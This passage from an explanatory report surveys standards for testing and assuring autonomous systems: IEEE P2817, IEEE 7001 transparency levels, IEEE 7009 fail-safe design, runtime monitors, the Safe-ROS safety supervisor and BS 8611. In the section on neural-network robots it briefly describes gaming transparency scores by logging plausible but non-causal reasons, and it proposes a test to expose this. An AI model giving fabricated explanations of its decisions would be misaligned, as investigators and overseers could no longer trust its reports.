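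IDA acknowledged that licensure needs techniques that engineers would have to invent or adapt from other work. The appendices cover requirements and metrics, formal methods, simulation and systems that learn. One deals with a "normative oracle". In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an outcome was correct. This is easy to decide for a calculator, but for the drone somebody has to judge, consistently across hundreds of flights, whether abandoning an inspection in a light gust was prudent or overcautious.

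### The US Defense Department's guidebook

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses many of the same topics as P2817 and is already available. It lists 13 challenges, from vague requirements to systems that keep learning, and includes a matrix that test teams can use to find candidate methods for each challenge, much as a P2817 user would choose a template. The methods include formal verification, simulation, adversarial testing, runtime assurance and assurance cases.

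The guidebook's approach to evidence is close to licensure. It recommends testing in repeated rounds and aggregating the evidence as a system's abilities grow. One of its methods, "task-based certification", approves a system for particular tasks. The bridge drone might be approved to photograph girders but not to land on them. Licensure puts more emphasis on how permissions expand over time, which the guidebook addresses partly through continued testing after the military accepts a system.

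The Department of Defense guidebook is mainly for independent government test teams and covers only military systems that act physically in the world. P2817 is for anyone, and according to the 2022 description it may extend to systems with no direct contact with the physical world. Independence matters because the guidebook also warns that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. If the same engineers develop and test a system, no one else is there to challenge their conclusions.

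Like the IEEE draft, the guidebook is not binding. It states that it "is not a directive", although the department's separate policies do bind its programmes.

### Whether a guide needs a threshold

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a paper by outside researchers, describes P2817 as an effort to standardise verification methods. But a guide sets no requirements that a firm could fail to meet, so the drone firm could stop after 60 approaches, or after six, and still advertise that it had followed IEEE's guide.

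The group's early discussions support this criticism. Participants in 2014 expected developers to put performance first and to do verification "to the extent necessary but no further". Under a guide, developers need to do only what a customer, insurer or regulator insists on, which may be nothing. The participants also wanted to ensure that developers do not write the tests for their own systems, which is harder to guarantee when a guide helps users design their own process.

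The reply is that no single threshold could suit such different systems. Redfield contrasts a research robot, which runs for about two hours and can fail often with negligible consequences, with a military one that may run for months in varied conditions and whose mistakes can be catastrophic. Industrial systems fall in between: their mistakes are expensive, but their environment is more predictable. A limit strict enough for the military system would stop most university research, and loosening it to allow that research would make it useless to the military.

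It is also unclear where a threshold would come from. The 2014 report identifies how much evidence is enough as the core problem of the field. It describes the foundations of regulators' existing thresholds as "murky at best", because nobody fully understands why the certification processes work. If that is right, a number in P2817 would look more authoritative than it should.

This reply is convincing against a universal number, but not against all requirements. IEEE 1012 already varies its requirements with the consequences of failure. A standard for autonomous systems could likewise set no figure itself but require developers to state one before testing starts, justify it by the harm a failure could do, and have somebody outside the team accept it. The drone firm would fail such a standard if it flew 60 approaches and only then decided that 60 were enough. As a guide, P2817 can recommend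 these steps but cannot require them.

For now, the customer has to supply the missing requirements. The bridge owner could let the firm use P2817 to plan its work. The contract could then require fewer than one violation in 100 approaches at 95% confidence, require an outside engineer to be present at the flights, and prohibit flying over traffic until that engineer has signed the results.

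## Transparency as something that can be tested: IEEE 7001

An outside engineer who signs off a drone's test flights needs to know the results, how the firm ran the flights, what the drone detected and why it turned back when it did. IEEE 7001, the "Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems", sets out what information of this kind a system and its makers should provide, and to whom. Unlike the draft guide P2817, it contains requirements that a system can fail to meet.

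The project began in December 2016, and IEEE approved the standard five years later and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It belongs to the IEEE 7000 series on ethics in engineering. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described the draft standard in *IEEE P7001*. They cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle, but complain that each set defines it vaguely and differently.

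IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system, or its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be truthful, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and presented in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. According to IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), the standard covers robots and software-only systems such as chatbots, including those that use machine learning, as well as their training data. It does not give advice on designing a transparent system.

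### Why certifiers and investigators need it

Suppose the hospital delivery robot stops in time in 300 trials with volunteers in a mock corridor. A certifier who sees only the results can confirm that it stopped. But if all the volunteers wore reflective vests, the robot may have learned to stop for the vests, which patients do not wear. The certifier could discover this from the test plan, the training data or a record of what the robot detected. Similarly, IEEE 7001's statement of purpose notes that verification and validation depend on finding out how and why a system made a correct decision. The certifier can check the stopping distance in those 300 trials without transparency, but needs it to check whether the robot will stop for patients on the ward.

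Accident investigators have a harder task because they cannot rerun the accident. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose simple event recorders showed what went wrong but not why. If the delivery robot knocks a patient over, a record of its speed might show that it never braked, but not whether the camera software failed to detect the patient or the route planner predicted that the patient would step aside. The developer needs to know which, because retraining the camera software will not fix the planner.

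### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

The standard names five groups of stakeholders: users, the public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). An assessor decides whether the feature a level requires is demonstrably present. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system would already have. It deliberately made the higher levels demanding, so some of them depend on techniques still under research.

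The table paraphrases the levels for users and investigators, as they apply to robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log covers sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
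| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a published standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | The robot explains itself continuously and adapts to the user | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot has to meet level 3 before it can reach level 4. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a developer may provide a simulation instead of a manual.

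For the public, level 1 requires that the system identify itself and that people be unlikely to mistake it for anything other than a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects, which may include pictures of passers-by. Certifiers start with documents, including a technical specification and an account of how the developer verified and validated the system. At level 3 they also get a simulation or other high-level model, and at higher levels they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests. For a system that learns, this includes where its training data came from. For lawyers, level 1 requires evidence of certified quality management. Level 2 adds an ethical risk assessment, level 3 a process of ethical governance, and level 4 complete audit trails for all of these.

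The text changed a little after Winfield and colleagues described it. In the version they described, level 5 for users was undefined and information had to be "honest". The later text defines level 5 and replaces "honest" with "truthful". *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes both changes. It uses a draft from August 2021, but Schor and colleagues found no significant differences between that draft and the published standard in the parts they used, mainly the definitions and the levels for users. Developers should still take the exact requirements from the published text, which IEEE provides free.

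### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Under the standard, a system transparency assessment scores an existing system, and a system transparency specification sets the levels a new design has to reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and motorised limbs. It holds conversations using a chatbot on the internet.

| Group | Level | Reason |
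|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | Parents get a manual that explains the risks, such as a child becoming addicted to the bear or trusting it too much, and there is an interactive guide online |
| Public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | It has a certificate under a European standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see descriptions of the system and its validation |
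| Investigators | 2 | It logs data as level 2 requires |
| Lawyers | 2 | They can see its ethical risk assessment |

When scoring the bear's transparency to investigators, the assessors assumed that the designers had added a data log, because the original bear had none and the risk assessment had identified this as a hazard. Without the log, the score would presumably have been 0.

Suppose the bear tells a child to climb onto a chair, and the child falls. A level 2 log would record what the child said and what the bear did, but it would not have to record why the chatbot chose that reply. Investigators would need level 4 to find that out. Raising the users' score also creates a privacy risk, because a bear that answers "why did you do that?" might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

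In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A robot whose only transparency measure is a good manual would therefore comply. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, so a supplier should report the level for every group. They accept that level 1 for a single group may be enough for a harmless product in a confined setting. For anything riskier, they recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment, for which BS 8611 provides a method.

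### Specifying a hospital vacuum cleaner

The example specification is for a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, made by a fictional company called nextVac. The company sets levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It also has to justify not setting higher levels. Users do not need a robot that answers questions, because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. Investigators can manage without a log of the reasons for its actions, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording these justifications lets anyone who later adds a learning component see which one no longer holds.

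One of nextVac's requirements would have been difficult to meet in 2021. Level 3 for investigators requires a log that follows an existing open or industry standard, and Winfield and colleagues note that there was no such standard for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a standard for robots that interact with people. The draft specifies a recorder, modelled on those in aircraft, for sensor readings, movements and decisions.

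In each record of the robot's operation, the draft requires only the robot's clock time and a checksum, which helps detect corrupted data. Developers can choose whether to include the fields for sensors, movements and decisions. This makes some sense because robots have different sensors, but a nearly empty log could follow the format. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. If it has room for 36,000 records and writes ten a second, it holds only the last hour. That may be enough to investigate a collision, but not how a child became addicted to a robot teddy bear over several months.

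### Transparency, explainability and correctness

IEEE 7001 treats explainability as the part of transparency that concerns how accessible a system's internal state and decisions are to non-experts. An investigator might be able to learn everything about a collision from the delivery robot's log, while the patient the robot hit could make no sense of it. The robot would then be transparent to the investigator but not explainable. A spoken explanation such as "I stopped because you were in my way" is easy to understand but leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know.

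Neither property makes a system correct. A robot could reach the top level for all five groups and still run into people, as long as its logs and explanations showed truthfully why it did so. RoboTED earns its score for lawyers because somebody carried out an ethical risk assessment and will show it to them, even though the assessment found that a child might come to believe the bear cares for them. A robot behind a locked fence might be quite safe and still score 0.

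Transparency can even make a system less safe to use. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to trust a model too much. For example, a nurse who has heard the delivery robot give ten sensible explanations may stop watching it.

### A robot whose reasons nobody can read

The standard is hard to apply to large neural networks. Suppose a new version of the delivery robot uses one network to turn camera images directly into wheel speeds, and stores every image, wheel command and number the network calculates. If the robot swerves into a drip stand, investigators can see the whole scene and may be able to reproduce the swerve by feeding the images back into the same version of the software. But they still cannot tell from the millions of stored numbers why the robot swerved.

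Winfield and colleagues ask whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but not understand the behaviour that results. They leave the question open, but the investigators' scale, which distinguishes a complete log from a readable one, gives a fairly clear answer for this robot. The robot meets level 2 but probably fails level 3, because the network goes straight from images to wheel speeds and may never make a separate decision, such as "overtake the trolley", that the robot could log. The levels are cumulative, so if it fails level 3, even excellent visualisation tools would not raise its score.

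Level 4 is easier to game. The developer could add a second program that names each decision in the log and writes a reason beside it, such as "trolley ahead". An assessor who checked only that reasons were present might award the level. But if the program only generates a plausible reason for each decision, its output does not meet the standard's definition, which requires truthful information relevant to causes.

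An assessor could test the logged reasons by editing the trolley out of the stored images and running the network again. If the robot still swerves, the trolley was probably not the cause. If 60 randomly chosen reasons all passed, this would support a failure rate below about one in 20, as the bridge drone's 60 clean approaches did. The test is imperfect, since an edited image may look odd enough to change the network's behaviour by itself, but it would provide much better evidence than a logged reason alone.

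In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) reviewed the October 2021 draft for the European Commission's research service as possible material for standards under the EU's AI Act. They found the guidance on logging decisions and internal events valuable, but warned that some of the highest levels demand explanations that may be difficult to achieve in practice or that rely on experimental methods. Winfield and colleagues accept that some techniques do not exist yet, but argue that an assessment is especially worthwhile when it exposes such a gap.

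### Whether two assessors would agree

Little research has examined the claim that the levels are testable. The best evidence comes from Schor and colleagues, who surveyed 40 people involved in designing autonomous systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 for users in one of two scenarios, a video site that moderates content or a lender that scores loan applicants. The scenarios and the levels recommended for them came from the standard's appendices. Only four interviewees thought the level they considered was appropriate, while eleven thought so under certain conditions and seven did not.

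One product manager objected that an explanation of a decision may not tell rejected loan applicants how to improve their chances, which is what they need to know. A software engineer raised a more basic problem with level 1, which requires "accessible information". The engineer could not say whether a system had met this requirement without knowing who the users were, what they needed to know and whether any had a disability. For the same reason, two assessors could easily disagree about whether a robot's manual is accessible, though it would be much easier to settle whether the robot has a data log.

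The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. Half of the respondents rated level 2 difficult to provide, compared with 35% for level 3 and 39% for level 4, although each level is meant to be harder than the one below. The sample was small, and few participants seem to have worked on robots. Most interviewees did not use standards when designing the parts of a system that users see, so some of their doubts may reflect unfamiliarity.

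A developer could also ask users how transparent they find a robot's behaviour. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a questionnaire scale for this. The scale would help detect a "why did you do that?" function whose answers users can't understand, which a check for the function's presence could miss. It would not detect an explanation that is clear but false, so it complements the standard's test but cannot replace it.

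### Use since publication

Few uses of the standard are documented. There seems to be no published assessment of a commercial product against IEEE 7001 and no public certificate, though companies may have made assessments without publishing them.

Researchers have used IEEE 7001 in at least one experiment. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* (Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024) reports the reactions of 146 people to a robot shop assistant in a mock hardware store. In one of five conditions, the researchers put up explanatory signs based on the standard. A hidden operator chose the robot's words and gestures throughout, as is common in such research, so the experiment could not test whether the standard makes a robot's own decisions clearer.

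IEEE's CertifAIEd certification programme covers transparency, but it has its own criteria. The version that Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed dates from December 2019, two years before IEEE approved 7001. A buyer should therefore not treat a CertifAIEd certificate as a 7001 score.

Winfield and colleagues hoped that the general standard would lead to more precise versions for fields such as cars and healthcare, and suggested this as one sign of its success. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group, but newer work on transparency is going on elsewhere. CEN/CLC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), a European adoption of an international standard, classifies the information that different stakeholders may need. Another IEEE group is drafting P8000.1, a method for grading AI systems on transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness, and approved its first draft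 in April 2026, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group*.

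## Failing safely: IEEE 7009, runtime monitors and independent safety systems

IEEE 7009-2024, the "Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems", is about limiting harm when a system fails, while the logs that IEEE 7001 calls for help investigators understand the failure afterwards. An autonomous system may be somewhere that makes stopping dangerous, so switching it off, the obvious way to limit harm with most machines, may not work.

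### When stopping is dangerous

A fail-safe system does little or no harm when it fails. In a lift, for example, electricity holds the brake open, so a power cut closes it. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, as an airliner does when it loses an engine. A minimum-risk condition is the state that leaves people in the least danger once a system cannot continue normally, which for a lift is nearly always standing still.

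The safe state for a driverless car depends on the road. Suppose the main computer fails at 70 mph in the middle lane of a motorway and the car stops where it is. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 145 metres to stop, and in fog may not see the stopped car from that far away. The hard shoulder would be safer and the next service area safer still, but the car can reach them only if its steering, its brakes and some of its perception still work. To fail safely, it therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that these systems keep working for a few minutes after the failure.

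A drone surveying a mine has fewer good options. If it loses track of its position, it cannot reliably fly back to the entrance, and hovering only drains the battery. Landing might put it in front of a truck on a haul road, or under a loose roof where nobody can safely fetch it. Its designers may need a different response for each part of the mine, and a way for the drone to tell which part it is in. The University of York's SACE guidance on safety assurance has one activity for assuring that a system recognises the boundary of its intended operating conditions, and another for defining and validating a minimum-risk strategy for when it is outside them.

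### What IEEE 7009 covers

Like IEEE 7001, IEEE 7009 contains requirements. IEEE (2024) describes it as a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, meant for users and regulators as well as developers. The full text is 45 pages and free to download.

The standard's working group calls it a "requirement-based framework". IEEE (2024) indexes it under terms including anomalous behaviour, residual risk, tolerance factor, regulatory context and responsible stakeholder. These terms suggest that somebody decides how much risk is acceptable in a particular setting, and the designers then show that the fail-safe mechanisms keep the risk within that limit. For the mine drone, the responsible person might be the mine's safety manager, who could accept the loss of a drone but not a landing on the haul road.

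*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a progress report from the working group, lists three sources of failure: the natural stresses of the environment, inadequate models of that environment, and wear. The drone might face all three if dust gets into a rotor, its map lacks a newly dug tunnel and its battery ages. A current sensor on the motor could reveal the dust, and a voltage reading could reveal the battery's wear, but the drone may have no sign that its map is wrong until it hits a wall. The group also worked through two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one, where a developer may have no regulator to say which risks are tolerable.

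The group originally planned to cover more. The scope in IEEE's project request, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), included a sentence covering ways to test how safely a system fails, grade the result "on a scale from weak to strong" and certify it, along with advice on improving a system that did badly. The published scope omits that sentence, but StandICT, an online catalogue of standards, still prints the original wording, so a buyer could easily expect the standard to provide a grade.

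A general scale would have been hard to design because the quality of a fail-safe response depends on where the failure happens. On a blocked city street, a car that stops in its lane may respond better than one that pulls over, even though stopping in lane seems the weaker response. A drone that always lands at once does well above an empty floor but badly above a crowd. IEEE 7001 could keep its scale from 0 to 5 because an assessor can check whether a log or a manual exists. Without a scale, a mine operator who wants to compare two drones has to write the test scenarios.

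### How the group made it, and from what evidence

IEEE authorised the project on 15 June 2017, approved the standard on 20 May 2024 and published it on 5 July 2024. The ballot was due to start in December 2018 but began about five years late, running from November 2023 to March 2024.

The group also released a list of the literature it had collected. In *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, Wallace, the group's chair, counts 505 entries. Of these, 365 (72%) are reviews that combine earlier research, 70 (14%) are individual empirical studies and 44 are standards. The small share of empirical studies matters less because one review may cover dozens of them. Relevance may be a bigger weakness, since many of the older entries concern conventional software or industrial accidents.

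The list, *7009X EB*, includes sources as varied as the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, the failure report on the first Ariane 5 rocket and a well-known spoof review that looked for randomised trials of parachutes. BS 8611 appears twice. The last version before the ballot, from June 2023, had only 322 entries. Later versions added sources for a follow-on project and some works that had been available earlier but the group had left out.

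Wallace warns that a source's presence on the list does not mean it influenced the standard. Each entry gives a year, a title, a link, and the project and version it belongs to, but nothing that connects it to a particular requirement. An engineer who doubts a requirement therefore cannot use the list to find the research behind it.

### How a runtime monitor works

A system has to detect a failure before it can respond to it, and developers often use a runtime monitor to do this. The draft guide P2817 covers how to fit such runtime assurance into a wider verification process. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes monitors as useful when nobody can model the environment accurately enough, because they check the model's assumptions while the system runs.

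A monitor for the motorway car's brakes could work as follows, with illustrative figures:

1. Engineers write down a property: within 0.3 seconds of a command for full braking, the car slows by at least 4.5 metres per second squared.
2. While the car drives, the monitor receives each brake command and the readings of a motion sensor.
3. It compares the two. If the software commands full braking and the car slows by only 3 metres per second squared, the property is false.
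4. The monitor records the violation, alerts somebody or passes the result to another part of the system.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes three types of monitoring by what the monitor does about violations. In runtime verification, it only flags them. In runtime adaptation, it takes remedial action afterwards, and in runtime enforcement, it prevents them. Enforcement suits a property such as "never command more than 70 mph", because the monitor can block the command. The monitor cannot enforce the braking property, because blocking a command does not improve the car's brakes.

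The braking monitor's reading also doesn't show why the car is slowing too little, since worn brake pads and a snowy road could produce the same reading. Gautham (2022) notes in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* that braking that would prevent a collision in ordinary conditions may come too late on snow, where the car needs to brake earlier. A monitor that checks only whether the car braked would accept the braking in both cases.

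Even when the cause is known, something has to choose a response. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists four kinds: correcting the course, continuing with reduced speed or capability, halting temporarily, and aborting. For the car with weak brakes, the choice depends on whether the brakes are still getting worse. If they are not, slowing down may be enough. The car's braking distance at 70 mph has grown from about 98 metres to 163, and slowing to 54 mph would bring it back to 98. If the brakes are getting worse, the car should leave the motorway, and if they are about to fail completely, it may need to use the hard shoulder immediately. Choosing between these responses requires a forecast of the brakes' condition, a map and a view of the traffic, and the monitor has none of them.

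Research and practice both show this gap between detection and response. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) shows how to generate monitors for a robot from a diagram of its possible faults and attacks, but leaves triggering the right recovery to future work. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, 34 developers reported how their systems handle violations. The two most common answers were notifying a human operator (30%) and handing control to the operator (20%). Both responses require an available operator who can react in time, which a sleeping passenger cannot do.

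Monitors use memory, computing time and sometimes network capacity, and they raise false alarms. Suppose the braking monitor raises one false alarm in every 10,000 brake applications and a car brakes 100 times an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars in continuous use would have ten false alarms an hour. If every alarm made a car stop in its lane, the monitor might cause more accidents than faulty brakes would. Lowering the deceleration threshold from 4.5 to 3.5 metres per second squared would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would miss the early stages of wear.

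### P7009.1: intervening in a system already in service

P7009.1, the follow-on project to IEEE 7009, will define capabilities that support interventions when a system in operation behaves anomalously, according to its IEEE project page, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. These capabilities are meant to form part of a safety management system, which is an organisation's arrangements for reporting, investigating and controlling risks.

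This moves some of the responsibility from the machine to its operator. If six of a mine's 40 drones made heavy landings in the same tunnel over a month, but each landing was within limits, no drone's monitor would report anything. Somebody who compared the records could spot the pattern, close the tunnel to drones and find that a new ventilation fan was pushing them down. The P7009.1 working group's literature search terms suggest that it has this kind of investigation in mind, as they include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident". Many of the sources it has gathered so far come from hospitals' reporting of patient-safety incidents.

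The P7009.1 group had begun collecting sources by July 2024, and IEEE authorised the project on 12 November that year. Farrell and colleagues still listed the standard as forthcoming in June 2026. If the usual 48-month limit applies, the group has until late 2028 to finish it. Operators can use IEEE 7009 to judge how a system should be designed to fail, but the series does not yet include a finished standard on when to step in.

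### Safe-ROS: a safety system that oversees a robot

Some developers separate the software that decides when to intervene from the rest of the robot's software. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot's ordinary control system runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used toolkit for connecting a robot's software components. The control system estimates the robot's position and plans its routes by probabilistic methods, which occasionally produce unsafe movements. A second, much simpler system monitors for danger and can override the control system.

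The team gave this safety system one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A program reads the robot's laser scanner, and if the shortest distance is below the limit, it gives a software agent the belief "too close". The agent's only rule is to send a stop request when it acquires that belief. Another program, the orchestrator, normally passes the control system's speed commands to the wheels, but after a stop request it replaces them with zero.

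To verify the agent, the team first wrote the requirement in structured English. A tool called FRET translated it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula requires that whenever the agent is too close, it stops at some later point. The team then used two verification tools and two kinds of trial.

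| What the team checked | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's rule | AJPF, a model checker for agent programs | Whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped |
| The orchestrator's logic | Dafny, a language with automatic proof | After a stop request the output speed is zero; otherwise commands pass through unchanged |
| The robot in a simulated waste store | A mission to three inspection points and back | The safety system stopped the robot repeatedly |
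| The real robot in a laboratory | Cones and barrels, some of which the team moved during the mission | The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit |

The proofs establish less than the original requirement. The formula replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because the model checker cannot express time limits, so a robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy it. At half a metre per second, the real robot covers the whole 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The formula also refers to the agent's beliefs, not the robot's motion. The agent adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the request, without measuring the robot's speed, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

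Another possible problem is that the formula checked on the agent is trivially true. The code that Benjumea and colleagues print for the agent's simulated surroundings generates the belief "stopped" at random but does not generate "too close". Unless another part of the code does, nothing ever triggers the rule. The Dafny proof covers a model of the orchestrator, but the robot runs a version written in Python.

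The trials fill some of these gaps because they involve real wheels and delays. However, the team does not report how many times it ran them, so the results cannot support a failure rate like the one calculated for the bridge drone. In the simulation, the safety system intervened so often that the team had to retune the route planner, and it still intervened several times after that. The team takes these interventions as evidence that the safety system is effective and necessary, but they also mean that the robot depends on it heavily. A safety function that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about once in 83 years if needed monthly, but about every 100 days if needed ten times a day.

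The safety system is not yet independent either. It shares a computer and a laser scanner with the control system it monitors, which the team accepted for a prototype. If two systems each missed one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle only once in a million. With a shared scanner, both would miss a sheet of glass that the laser does not detect. A crash of the shared computer could also disable both.

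The orchestrator makes this worse by letting the robot move unless it receives a stop request. If the agent crashes while the robot is driving normally, the robot keeps driving without protection. An orchestrator designed like the lift brake would pass on speed commands only while the agent kept sending an "all clear", so a crash would stop the robot.

Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot that stops near a hazard is not necessarily in a safe state, and that in a waste store people might be unable to retrieve it. They suggest that a later version could guide the robot back to a door using waypoints stored in the safety system. They concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the present version does, whereas returning to a door needs software. That software would have to estimate the robot's position and follow a route around obstacles, tasks the team could not verify in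 the ordinary control system.

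## Physical and ethical hazards of robots: the BSI robotics committees and BS 8611

IEEE 7009 and runtime monitors deal with systems that fail, but a robot can also harm people while working as its designers intended. A factory arm can crush a hand by following its program, and a patient can become so attached to a care robot that losing it causes distress. BSI's robotics committee, AMT/10, deals mainly with physical safety, and its subcommittee AMT/10/1 deals with ethics.

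### The two committees

According to BSI's *AMT/10*, the committee is responsible for the UK's input to ISO/TC 299, the ISO committee on robotics, and to part of the work of CEN/TC 310, a European committee. AMT/10 covers industrial robots, medical care robots and the safety of personal care robots. BSI has separate documents for automated vehicles. AMT/10 has 43 projects in progress, including several on robots that inspect power lines, cable tunnels and substations.

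In spring 2025, for example, BSI invited comments on a proposed international standard for walking robots. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from a UK trade association, gave 12 April as the deadline. A factory manager worried about a two-legged robot falling on someone could comment without joining AMT/10. However, the comment would influence only the UK's position, and ISO lists 33 participating members in ISO/TC 299.

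BSI expects robots to come into close contact with the public as they spread beyond industry, and asks its subcommittee AMT/10/1 to address the ethical questions this raises, from design to deployment. BS 8611 is the only standard the subcommittee has published.

### Who decides what the robot does

The international safety standards are based on different assumptions about who chooses a robot's actions. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for manufacturers and another for integrators, the firms that build robots into installations such as welding cells. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions and found that the standard now covers cybersecurity and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past a guard to free a jammed part. The 2025 edition also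 includes much of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that limits force, pressure and speed where people and robots work together.

ISO 10218 seems to be written for robots whose actions people decide in advance. Its vocabulary includes "task program" and "teaching", which suit an arm that repeats the same weld all day. If a learned component determines how the robot picks up each part, the limits on force and speed still protect the worker beside it, but they do not help anyone judge whether the method is a good one. The 2025 edition also excludes healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public, and applications involving mobile platforms, so the hospital delivery robot is excluded on all three grounds.

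ISO 13482, by contrast, allows for robots that make their own decisions. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) points out that the hazards in the 2014 edition include incorrect autonomous decisions and people's failure to notice the robot, but not ethical hazards. A second edition will extend the standard from personal care robots to service robots for personal and commercial use.

The draft of that edition (ISO, 2024) has a separate clause on autonomous decisions and actions. The clause covers inherently safe design, safeguards, information for use, and verification and validation, as the draft does for most other hazards. It takes up about one page, compared with about eight on robot motion. The draft also has a section on mental stress, so the division between physical safety and ethics is not strict. According to ISS, Serbia's standards body, the final draft was registered for formal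 approval in July 2025. ISO still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026, so the 2014 edition remains current.

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fully covers a robot that has to keep its balance. BSI explains that the first does not address the risks of mobility, the second does not apply in industrial environments, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. Cutting the power, the usual safe response, may also be dangerous, because a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on somebody.

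ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap for industrial robots, and the text had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project began in July 2025 and should take three years. The standard's scope depends on how a robot stays upright, regardless of who or what chooses its tasks. It would therefore cover both a humanoid that plans its own work and one that follows a fixed program, although even the latter has to determine its own foot placement many times a minute.

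### What BS 8611 covers

BS 8611 extends the idea of a hazard beyond injury. According to Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, the standard defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

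The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of employment. Physical hazards also have an ethical side because they cause fear and stress. A delivery robot that repeatedly passes within a few centimetres of a frail patient may do ethical harm without touching the patient.

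*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade-press summary of the first edition, reports that the foreword rules out both quoting the standard as a specification or code of practice and claiming compliance with it. A supplier that advertises a "BS 8611-compliant" robot is therefore misusing the standard, even if the company has followed it carefully.

The same foreword says that the 2016 edition does not address "non-embodied autonomous systems", meaning those that are only software. This is a significant gap, since a lonely patient could come to depend on a chatbot as easily as on a robot. IEEE 7001 applies to both. BSI (2023) describes the second edition entirely in terms of robots and does not mention the exclusion, so there is no public sign that BSI has dropped it. A chatbot developer could still use the list of hazards, but the guide may not cover systems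 that are only software, for which BSI has a separate AI committee.

BSI began the revision in July 2021 because new types of robot had brought new ethical issues. BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the proposal for the revision, named three parts to update so that users could identify ethical risks better:

- Table 1, the table of hazards
- Clause 5, on ethical guidelines and measures
- Clause 7, on verification and validation

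BSI's description of the published edition confirms these changes, along with editorial corrections and renumbering, but does not explain what changed in each part. It does show that the scope broadened from the design and application of robots in the 2016 edition, as quoted in AI Standards Hub's *BS 8611:2016 Robots and robotic devices*, to their whole lifecycle in the 2023 edition. The proposal also warned that the suggested mitigations may not be enough in every scenario.

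### The method applied to a care robot

Suppose a rehabilitation service lends a robot to stroke patients for six weeks. The robot leads their daily exercises at home, chats with them and praises their progress. One patient, who lives alone, starts refusing visits because they interrupt time with the robot, and is distraught when the service collects it.

The middle column of the table summarises the advice in the 2016 edition. The robot, the patients and all the figures are illustrative.

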